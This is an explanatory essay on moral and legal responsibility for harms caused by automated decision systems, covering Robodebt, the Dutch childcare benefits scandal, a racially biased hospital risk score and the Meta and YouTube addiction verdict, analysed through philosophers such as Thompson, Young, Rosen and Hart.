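The idea came from the compliance branch of Human Services, which was under pressure to find savings. In a June 2014 paper, staff there misread one section of the Social Security Act as general permission to average income. They were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew then that the method was unlawful.

Within months, officials could much less easily plead ignorance. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, the separate department responsible for the legislation, advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with it. In the same year Human Services compared averaged debts with the amounts its staff calculated manually and found that just over 95 per cent differed. Officials therefore had a measured error rate before the scheme began. They also knew the relevant precaution under Hand's test, since compliance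 officers had been checking with employers for years, but checking cost money that the scheme was supposed to save.

In January 2015 Social Services repeated its objections. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, responded by rewording a draft brief to the minister, Scott Morrison, to remove any mention of averaging or a need to change the law. Social Services got a warning about the law restored in the final version, which Morrison signed on 20 February. Within a fortnight, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal, leaving out averaging and stating that no legislation was required. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

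Warnings continued after the launch. About 60 per cent of the people in a 2015 pilot did not respond to the department, so averaging would be the normal outcome, although officials later called it a last resort. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, in January 2017. By then newspapers had reported many demonstrably wrong debts, and the country's main welfare council had written to the minister explaining the problem with averaging.

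The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry that could have stopped the scheme. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then sent it with the false explanation that Human Services had since changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. The head of Social Services signed a letter assuring the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful, without asking whether his department held any advice about this. The Ombudsman gave that letter substantial weight in his April 2017 report, which ministers then cited as proof that the scheme was lawful.

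Others recognised that the method was legally unsound but could not stop its use. In March 2017 a tribunal member held that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services, in draft, that the method was impermissible. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director, repeatedly urged her superiors to act on the draft, but Social Services paid the firm's bill and never had the advice finalised.

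Two recipients eventually challenged averaging in the Federal Court. Human Services recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on the practice. Deanna Amato sued a few months later. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's pay had been steady. The government ended the practice in November and settled with Amato, and the court made a declaration consistent with the Solicitor-General's conclusion.

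### Who paid

Amato's case led to a class action on behalf of everyone with an averaged debt. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on unjust enrichment. Under that claim, a party must return money it had no right to, and the court does not need to find that anyone behaved badly. The government then refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts.

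The parties settled the rest of the class action in November 2020, and Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. According to Services Australia, recipients shared about $112 million the following year. Murphy wrote in his judgment that ministers and senior public servants should have known averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they had actually known it was unlawful, and he thought a "stuff-up" was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

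The Royal Commission's evidence made that choice look less safe. The claimants appealed in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to a new settlement, worth $548.5 million in total according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), including $475 million in compensation. Justice Beach (2026) approved it on 23 June in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The revised claims alleged misfeasance in public office, a wrong that officials commit when they knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers. Because the case settled, the court did not decide whether any official had done so. About 125,000 people registered, SBS reported, so the average payment will be roughly $3,800. The Department of Social Services expected the first payments before the end of 2026 (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*).

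Taxpayers funded all of this. The scheme had already lost money before the second settlement. The Royal Commission estimated that it saved about $406 million, against a budgeted $4.77 billion, and cost $971 million. Any incentive that liability created for the responsible officials was weak, because it affected them only through the budgets of departments that several of them had left.

### Who was to blame

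Disciplinary and anti-corruption bodies dealt with individuals separately and more slowly. In September 2024 a taskforce of the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times. Campbell committed twelve of the breaches, including failing to ensure that anyone sought legal advice, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

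The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. It reconsidered after an inspector found fault with how its head had handled a conflict of interest. Its *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 about whether the scheme would use averaging, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services who had raised objections in 2015, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission is not referring either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions from the investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. The investigation cleared Morrison, Campbell and two other officials of corrupt conduct.

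Officials cleared of corruption can still be to blame. The investigators agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms and called what had happened serious maladministration. The law they applied covers dishonesty and breach of trust, and largely leaves out people who were merely incurious about a scheme that was hurting the public.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands*. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to find anyone who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each official personally, by what they contributed and whether they could plead ignorance or compulsion. He thought ignorance was a weak excuse when the official should have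 expected that kind of mistake. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top regardless of what they did, and he also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added three further obstacles to accountability: the belief that bugs are inevitable, the habit of blaming the computer, and the practice of owning software while disclaiming liability for it. She also distinguished accountability from liability to pay compensation, so a party that pays may still have to answer for its conduct. Robodebt is a clear example because the largest payments came from an institution, which cannot feel shame or lose a job as a person can.

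Thompson's method works better on Robodebt than the number of officials involved would suggest, because the warnings got through. In the home-care example, the manager never learned of the daughter's calls. In Robodebt, Social Services told Human Services that averaging was legally doubtful, and people then removed the warning from a draft, withheld it or explained it away. Sharing responsibility with many others does not excuse them.

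Morrison's case is harder, and the two inquiries disagree about it. The Royal Commission found that he had signed a brief that warned the law would have to change, then took a proposal to Cabinet stating that it would not. It held that he should have asked why, and that by failing to do so he allowed Cabinet to be misled. The New Daily (2023) reported that Morrison rejected every adverse finding. The National Anti-Corruption Commission took his side, reasoning that his proposal was one of 51 from the same portfolio, that ministers had to rely on their departments' checks to get through the work, and that he probably would not have noticed the inconsistency.

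The dispute is about culpable ignorance, as in the case of the unread instruction booklet at the gym. The workload argument would be very strong if the minister had never seen the warning, but it is weaker because he had signed it less than five weeks earlier. Still, officials who hide a problem from their minister make him more likely to miss it. Marise Payne, then Minister for Human Services, has a better claim to be excused. The Royal Commission accepted that she was entitled to rely on the assurance in the proposal.

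The involvement of many officials did obscure blame in one respect. The two corruption findings concern lies told to colleagues and to the Ombudsman, and neither is about the false debts or the deaths. Each inquiry examined a limited part of the officials' conduct and found a similarly limited fault, so the official record contains no individual wrong on the scale of the harm. Each person's responsibility may still be great because, as the philosopher Robert Nozick observed, assigning responsibility to one person does not leave less for others. Two officials who together conceal a danger may each be fully to blame for what follows.

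In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, unlike in Robodebt, part of the system had learned its own rule. The Dutch tax authority made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often in full, over errors as small as a missing signature. From 2013 it also used a learned risk model to help select applications for staff to check. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials who reviewed a high-scoring family received no explanation of the score. These officials could not have worked out why a family had been selected, whereas an Australian official could have checked Robodebt's arithmetic on paper. But people had chosen to give the model nationality as an input, and the ruinous repayments came from an ordinary legal rule that ministers defended and courts upheld. A parliamentary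 committee criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the judges. The government resigned in January 2021, and its prime minister won the election two months later.

### Responsibility for what happens next

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought blame was unsuited to some injustices. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) she described harms that arise because many people follow accepted rules and pursue reasonable aims, as shoppers do when they buy clothes made in sweatshops. In her view, people who contribute to these harms are not guilty, but they share a forward-looking responsibility to join others in changing the social structure that produces them. How much each should do depends on their power over that structure, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it, and their ability to act collectively.

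Young's account would be far too lenient if applied to the whole of Robodebt. Giving the Ombudsman a false explanation went beyond following accepted rules, and Young herself kept ordinary blame for identifiable wrongs. Her account fits the background conditions much better, since they would have remained even if every official with a finding against them had been dismissed. Governments had come to treat the welfare budget as a dependable source of savings. Ministers talked about welfare cheats, although the Royal Commission found that fraud was minuscule. Departments habitually kept their legal advice to themselves.

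Most of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme are duties of the kind Young describes. They include consulting welfare groups before a new compliance program begins, attaching legal advice to budget proposals, publishing the rules that automated systems apply, and stopping vulnerability indicators from expiring automatically. By February 2026 the government had reported carrying out the recommendations on legal advice in budget proposals.

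Young held that victims share this responsibility too, because they have the strongest interest in change. Recipients and their advocates did much to end Robodebt, through online campaigns, tribunal appeals and the two court cases. But asking this of them is uncomfortable, since the scheme's basic unfairness was that it made recipients do the department's job. Power seems a better basis than interest for assigning responsibility here, and ministers and department heads had the most power.

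Martha Nussbaum objected, in her foreword to Young's book, that forward-looking responsibility cannot stay free of blame forever, because someone who had a duty to change things and did nothing has eventually done something wrong. That seems right, and it limits how long officials can use the structure as an excuse. The Royal Commission warned about automatic expiry in 2023, so a manager who now builds it into a new system has less excuse than one who let an indicator lapse in 2016 while following the system as he found it.

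## A hospital risk score: harm that nobody noticed

Officials kept Robodebt running despite repeated warnings. By contrast, the harm from a risk score that American hospitals used in the 2010s seems to have gone unnoticed until outside researchers compared the scores with medical records. The score steered extra care away from sick Black patients, even though the developer had deliberately left race out of the data.

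### What the researchers found

Many American hospitals run care-management programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places in these programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to rank their patients. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, tools like it ranked about 200 million people in the United States each year.

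The researchers had the program's inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted, which companies rarely let outsiders see. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrollment and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

Among patients with the same score, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the white patients' average of 3.8. The Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. The researchers simulated an even-handed selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to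 46.5 per cent. The study did not estimate how many people became sicker or died because they missed a place.

### How a score without race became biased

The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but insurance records do not measure need. The developer therefore used medical spending as a proxy, or measurable substitute. It trained the program to predict each patient's total medical spending for a year from the previous year's claims, which listed age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs.

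Sicker people generally cost more to treat, so predicting spending looked reasonable. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other causes, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. A program that predicts spending accurately will reproduce that gap.

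Suppose, with invented figures, that each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of spending for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A predicted cost of $8,000 then corresponds to four illnesses in a white patient and five in a Black patient. Both patients get the same score, and the cost prediction is correct for both.

By the researchers' test, a score *R* is unbiased for an outcome *Y* when E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, white], meaning that Black and white patients with equal scores have the same average outcome. The program came close to passing with spending as *Y*. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. It failed badly with the number of illnesses as *Y*, but a developer who checked the predictions only against spending would have found nothing wrong.

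Removing race from the inputs could not help, because the disparity was in the quantity the program predicted. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and note that the remaining data are usually biased too.

Changing the target did help. The researchers trained three new versions in the same way, again without race. When the target was total cost, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0 per cent for avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7 per cent for active chronic conditions. These figures are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve than the 46.5 per cent in the simulation, which relied on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be. However, the group selected by the chronic-conditions version accounted for only 12.1 per cent of all spending, against 16.5 per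 cent for the total-cost version, which matters to a hospital that runs the program partly to save money.

The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients after the researchers contacted it. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new prediction target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

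Newer work supports this diagnosis. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compared two models that differed only in their target, and found that predicting health instead of cost substantially reduced the racial gap. It used the artificial data that the original researchers released in place of real records to protect patients' privacy, so it adds little evidence about real hospitals. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) is more useful for judging developers, because its method identified the least biased of the three targets from 1,024 patient records, about 3 per cent of those available.

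### Whether not knowing is an excuse

Suppose that nobody at the developer ever compared patients' health by race, and that the hospital bought the score without asking whether anyone had. The philosopher Gideon Rosen gave the best-known argument for excusing them in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003). He argued that people who do wrong unknowingly are to blame for it only if they are to blame for their ignorance, and that they are to blame for their ignorance only if they culpably failed to do something earlier, such as run a test or ask a question. If they did not know they ought to have done that, the same reasoning applies to the earlier failure. On this argument, they are to blame only if the harm traces back to something they did, or failed to do, while knowing it was wrong.

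Rosen thinks it is hard to tell when someone has knowingly done wrong. People who skip a duty have often persuaded themselves that it does not matter this time, and from the outside this looks the same. He concludes that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame.

On this view, an analyst at the developer may be to blame if she thought "we really should check this by race" and then dropped the idea to meet a deadline. She is not to blame if the idea never occurred to her and she had not knowingly neglected some earlier duty to learn about such things. Likewise, the hospital's purchasing manager is to blame if she knew she should ask for evidence and did not bother, but not if she sincerely thought that testing was the vendor's job. Both organisations would still have a duty to fix the score, and might be liable. One awkward result is that the analyst who thinks of the test and puts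 it off is more open to blame than a colleague who never thinks about Black patients at all.

H. L. A. Hart had rejected the assumption behind this argument four decades earlier, in an essay on negligence and criminal responsibility. His example was a workman who throws slates off a roof into a busy street without looking. "I didn't think" is a poor excuse for the workman, because he could have thought. Hart asked first whether the person failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and second whether this person, with the capacities they actually had, could have taken them. The second question separates blame from the objective standard of negligence.

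For the developer, the answer to Hart's second question is plainly yes, since it ran the comparison on its own national data once somebody suggested it. The first question is harder. Predicting cost was normal across the industry, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used programs in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the score would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity. But researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients received less care for the same need, and common practice is not a complete defence in law. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, held tug owners responsible for lacking radios that hardly any tugs then carried, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt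 a sensible precaution.

Hart's test gives different results for different hospitals. A large academic hospital has statisticians, race data and full medical records, so it could have found the disparity, as the study at one such hospital showed. A small rural hospital may have had no one able to do this analysis, but someone there could still have asked the vendor what the score predicted.

George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) departs further from Rosen, because it does not require the person to have had any chance to choose. In one of Sher's examples, a mother named Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A dispute there takes up all her attention for hours, and she forgets the dog, which collapses. She never decided to take a risk, but Sher holds that she can still be responsible if she missed something a person in her situation should have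 noticed and the lapse came from the attitudes and traits that make her who she is.

On Sher's account, how much the developer is to blame depends on why nobody checked. If its staff thought constantly about insurers' savings and hardly at all about patients, their ignorance reflects what they cared about and counts against them. It counts less if a conscientious team had never learned how spending differs by race. By the same reasoning, a hospital looks bad if it audits every invoice but no risk scores. But a company has no character in Sher's sense, so applying his account means looking at the outlook of particular employees or treating the company's priorities as a rough equivalent. Rosen's defenders can also object that people do not choose most of their traits, and that it is unfair to blame them for a lapse they had no opportunity to prevent.

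In *From Normativity to Responsibility* (2011), Joseph Raz connected responsibility to competence. He argued that we are responsible for conduct that results from our powers of rational agency, including when those powers fail. We normally count on ourselves to perform certain actions successfully, such as moving a vase across a table. Someone who drops the vase cannot treat the accident as something that merely happened to them, as they could if a stranger had knocked their arm, because that would mean giving up their claim to be competent at such things. They are responsible for the accident in this sense, but not necessarily to blame for it.

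This account is demanding for the developer, which sells its skill at turning a vague aim such as "find the patients who need help" into something measurable. The hospital's special competence is judging how ill people are, and its doctors had a chance to use it when they decided whether to enroll many of the patients. Among those enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose patients at random within each band of scores, a difference that could be due to chance. But individual doctors can reasonably reply that they saw only their own patients, and that the disparity appears only when someone compares thousands of patients.

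Hart's account seems the most useful of the four here, because an inquiry can find out whether a check was easy and whether particular people could have run it, while Rosen's test depends on what somebody was thinking years ago. By Hart's standard, the developer deserves some blame, though less than it would if its competitors had not done the same thing. The large hospital deserves less blame than the developer, since it had bought expertise it reasonably thought it lacked.

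The study's publication in 2019 narrowed the disagreement. *A Bias Evaluation Checklist for Predictive Models* now tells reviewers to ask whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. A developer who reads that question and ignores it may be to blame even on Rosen's view. Still, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported in 2024 that there was no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking scores in use, so a developer can honestly try to check a score and miss something.

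Ignorance can also be spread across an organisation, a variant of the problem of many hands. *AI Health Literacy as a Foundation for Responsible AI in Healthcare* suggests that the data scientists may not have understood unequal access to care, the compliance staff may not have known how to test for bias, and the clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect undertreatment. Perhaps no one knew enough to raise an alarm, and the failure was never bringing the three groups together.

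### Discrimination without intent

American law has two concepts of discrimination, and they lead to very different conclusions about this score. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race, and claimants usually have to prove intent. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification, whatever anyone intended. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company required diplomas and test scores for jobs that employees without them did well.

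A disparate-treatment claim against the hospital would probably fail, since nobody used race or wanted the result. Under the disparate-impact test that courts apply in employment cases, the claimant must first show that the practice causes a significant disparity. The defendant must then show that the practice is necessary. If it does, the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the same purpose with less disparity. If that test applied here, the 26.3 per cent difference in illness would be strong evidence at the first stage, and the retrained versions would be strong evidence at the last. Rosen's question would not arise, because the test does not depend on what the developer knew.

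Patients are in a weaker legal position than employees. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers most hospitals because they receive federal money. But the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue to enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, which leaves enforcement largely to federal agencies. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such enforcement low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations. Employees can still bring their own claims because Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into employment law in 1991.

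Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in federally funded health programs, and a 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools", according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. A court later struck down the parts of the rule about gender identity, but not the section on decision tools. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the provisions the court left in place still stand.

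The rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The score in the study did not use race. The duty would cover it only because it used age and sex, so a hospital checking the list of inputs could easily overlook the racial disparity. The general ban on discriminating through such tools would still apply, but how much it helps Black patients depends on whether the government treats an unintended disparity as discrimination.

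### Colorado's division of fault

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a court must divide fault between an automated tool's developer and a deployer such as the hospital according to their relative fault. This applies when the tool materially influences a decision and someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws. The bill replaced a 2024 AI act that never took effect. Davis Polk (2026) notes that the replacement, signed in May 2026, drops the earlier act's duty of reasonable care and its requirement for impact assessments.

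Suppose a court awards a patient $100,000 and finds the developer 70 per cent at fault for choosing cost as the target and the hospital 30 per cent at fault for never checking. The developer owes $70,000 and the hospital $30,000. The developer cannot use a contract to make the hospital pay the developer's share, because the act voids such clauses in discrimination cases, but either may buy insurance. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. If the developer had sold the score only for forecasting budgets, and the hospital had decided to use it for choosing patients, the hospital alone would be liable. The product in the study was meant for choosing patients, so its developer could not use that defence.

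Whether an unintended disparity counts as discrimination depends on the laws that the act refers to. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that the act applies to health-care organisations. But the act exempts organisations covered by the federal health-privacy law from most of its sections, including those on disclosure and human review. The list of exemptions does not include the section on fault, so that section apparently applies to hospitals. But the list does include the section defining "deployer", so a hospital's lawyers could dispute this.

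Outside health care, developers must tell deployers about a tool's "known limitations" and known risks, so a developer who tests outcomes by race and finds a problem must report it, while one who never tests has little to disclose. The 2024 act's duty of reasonable care would have been better suited to harm that nobody noticed. Goodwin expects the liability provisions to encourage companies to keep testing anyway. That is plausible if claimants can discover that a disparity exists, but a rejected patient sees only the decision in their own case.

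The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reported in *A View from DC* on 20 November. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The state attorney general, who alone can enforce the disclosure duties, plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), submitted for the US Chamber of Commerce.

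Dividing fault by percentage also requires somebody to judge the percentages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 mock jurors accounts of accidental harm involving generative AI, and 36 per cent of them assigned some fault to the AI system itself. Once told that a system cannot bear legal fault, participants often moved part of its share to the victim or the user. The scenarios did not involve discrimination, so the result may not carry over to a hospital score. Colorado's act gives claimants some protection against having fault shifted to them, because a court may assign them a share of the liability only if existing law already allows it.

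## Social media feeds and teenagers: harm foreseen but not intended

Unlike the developer of the hospital score, Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, cannot say that it never looked for harm to teenagers, because its own researchers had studied them. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google, the owner of YouTube, to pay $6 million to a young woman who had used both companies' services compulsively since childhood. Nobody has suggested that either company wanted her to become depressed. The disputes are about whether the apps made her ill, and how far a lack of intent excuses a company that expected the harm.

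### How a ranked feed can do harm

Most social media feeds rank posts for engagement, which means how long people watch and how often they like, comment, share or come back. The ranking program predicts how a particular user will react to each post it could show them. It multiplies each predicted reaction by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest total first.

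Suppose a simple feed ranks videos only by predicted viewing time. A 14-year-old who worries about her weight usually watches videos of a friend's dog for 12 seconds and videos about extreme dieting for 40, so the feed puts a dieting video first. She watches it to the end, and the feed raises its predictions for similar videos and shows her more of them. Another girl watches a cooking video for 40 seconds because she enjoys it. The feed records 40 seconds for both girls but doesn't record how either of them feels afterwards.

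Other features prolong use regardless of what the videos are about. Infinite scroll loads new posts before the user reaches the end, so the feed has no natural stopping point. Autoplay starts the next video unless she stops it, and notifications prompt her to return after she has left.

Measuring users' mood might not reveal the problem. Suppose a new feature raises mood by 0.1 points on a ten-point scale for 90 out of 100 users and lowers it by 0.5 points for the other ten. The average rises by 0.04, so the feature looks beneficial. As with the hospital score, someone has to think of comparing the groups to find the harm.

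### The K.G.M. trial

The plaintiff, called K.G.M. in court papers and Kaley by her lawyers, was 20 at the time of the verdict. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, although Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) gives her Instagram age as 11. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to count her likes, withdrew from friends and family, and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

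She claimed that each company had negligently designed its service and negligently failed to warn users of the danger. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) listed seven questions for the jury. Two were whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and whether this was a substantial factor in harming Kaley. The other five were about the warning: whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, whether it should have known that users would not realise this, whether it failed to warn them adequately, whether a reasonable company would have done so, and whether the failure was a substantial factor in the harm. The jurors answered yes to all seven, and to the same seven questions about YouTube.

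Jurors had to answer yes on the verdict form even if they thought only that Meta *should* have known of the danger. News reports said the jury had found that the companies knew, but the form does not establish that.

The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently sided with the companies. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, holding Meta 70 per cent responsible and YouTube 30 per cent. It also found "malice, oppression, or fraud", which allowed it to add punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

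Her lawyers had shown the jury internal Meta documents about attracting children. One said that to "win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Another said that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although its minimum age is 13. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. Compulsive use is an obvious answer, since smokers who want to quit also keep buying cigarettes.

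After the verdict, Meta said teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google said the case rested on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it called a streaming platform, not a social media site. On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied both companies a new trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July that both had appealed.

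### Why her lawyers sued over design

A lawsuit about the posts Kaley saw would probably have failed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The girl in the dieting example could not ordinarily win damages from Instagram for what another user said about food.

Snapchat offered a filter that displayed the user's speed, and in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed crash argued that it encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because Snap had built the filter itself and the claim did not depend on anything a user had posted. Kaley's lawyers applied the same reasoning to infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, and families suing chatbot companies also make claims about design.

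Meta replied that infinite scroll had only led Kaley to other people's content. Meta has a point, because infinite scroll would not addict anyone without content to watch. But in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Kuhl held that a feature that drives someone to keep watching can itself be a cause of harm, even if the content is harmful too. Kuhl left the jury to decide whether the feature or the content had injured Kaley. Kuhl also rejected a free speech defence, reasoning that infinite scroll is unlike a publisher's choice of what to include in a compilation.

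The result is slightly artificial, because the jurors had to disregard the content of everything Kaley had watched for more than a decade, even though that content made up her experience of the apps. The rule also protects some harmful features more than others. Choosing a dieting video for an anxious girl is much more like an editor's decision than autoplay is, so ranking may be the hardest part of a feed to sue over. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, gives little weight to any of the trial outcomes until the appeal courts have ruled on Section 230 and free speech, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026).

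### Teenagers in general, and one teenager

The case also combined two questions that need different evidence: whether social media harms teenagers in general, and whether it harmed Kaley.

Large surveys find only a weak association between technology use and adolescents' well-being. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being among 355,358 adolescents. The study covered screens of every kind, and a correlation cannot show whether the technology use or the change in well-being came first. To examine the order of events, *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata and colleagues, 2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's social media use rose above that child's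 own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Something else, such as bullying, could still have caused both the increased use and the symptoms.

Better causal evidence comes from Facebook's early years, when it opened to one American college after another. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that had just gained access with students at colleges still waiting for it. Access worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Most of this happened before Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006, so a ranked feed cannot explain it. The researchers thought students were comparing themselves unfavourably with one another.

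Experiments have mostly recruited adults. Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid people to leave one of the two services for six weeks before the 2020 US election and compared them with people who left for only one week. Leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.041 standard deviations on average, an effect that seemed to come mainly from women under 25. In a smaller trial, *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth With Emotional Distress*, Thai and colleagues (2023) asked heavy users aged 17 to 25 with symptoms of anxiety or depression to limit social media to an hour a day. After three weeks they felt better about their appearance and weight than a control group did, but knowing they had been asked to cut back may have influenced their answers.

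A small average can hide a large effect on a few people. An average gain of 0.041 standard deviations could mean that every Instagram user improved by an amount hardly anyone would notice, or that one in ten improved substantially, by 0.41, and the rest not at all. In *The Effect of Social Media on Well-Being Differs from Adolescent to Adolescent*, Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned teenagers six times a day for a week. After scrolling through other people's posts, 46 per cent tended to feel better, 44 per cent felt no different and 10 per cent felt worse. The study was small and measured passing moods, but it shows why we can conclude little from a finding about the average teenager.

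A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population, and that conclusion still seems defensible. The evidence for harm to a minority is considerably stronger. Researchers know much less about how much of that harm comes from specific features such as infinite scroll or ranking, which a court needs to know when it considers a feed's design.

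Even proof that heavy social media use causes depression in some teenagers would not show that it caused a particular teenager's depression. Suppose ten in every 100 light users become depressed, compared with 15 in every 100 heavy users, and that heavy use causes the whole difference. This would be an alarming public health finding, but ten of the 15 depressed heavy users would have become depressed anyway, so the depression of any one of them probably has another cause.

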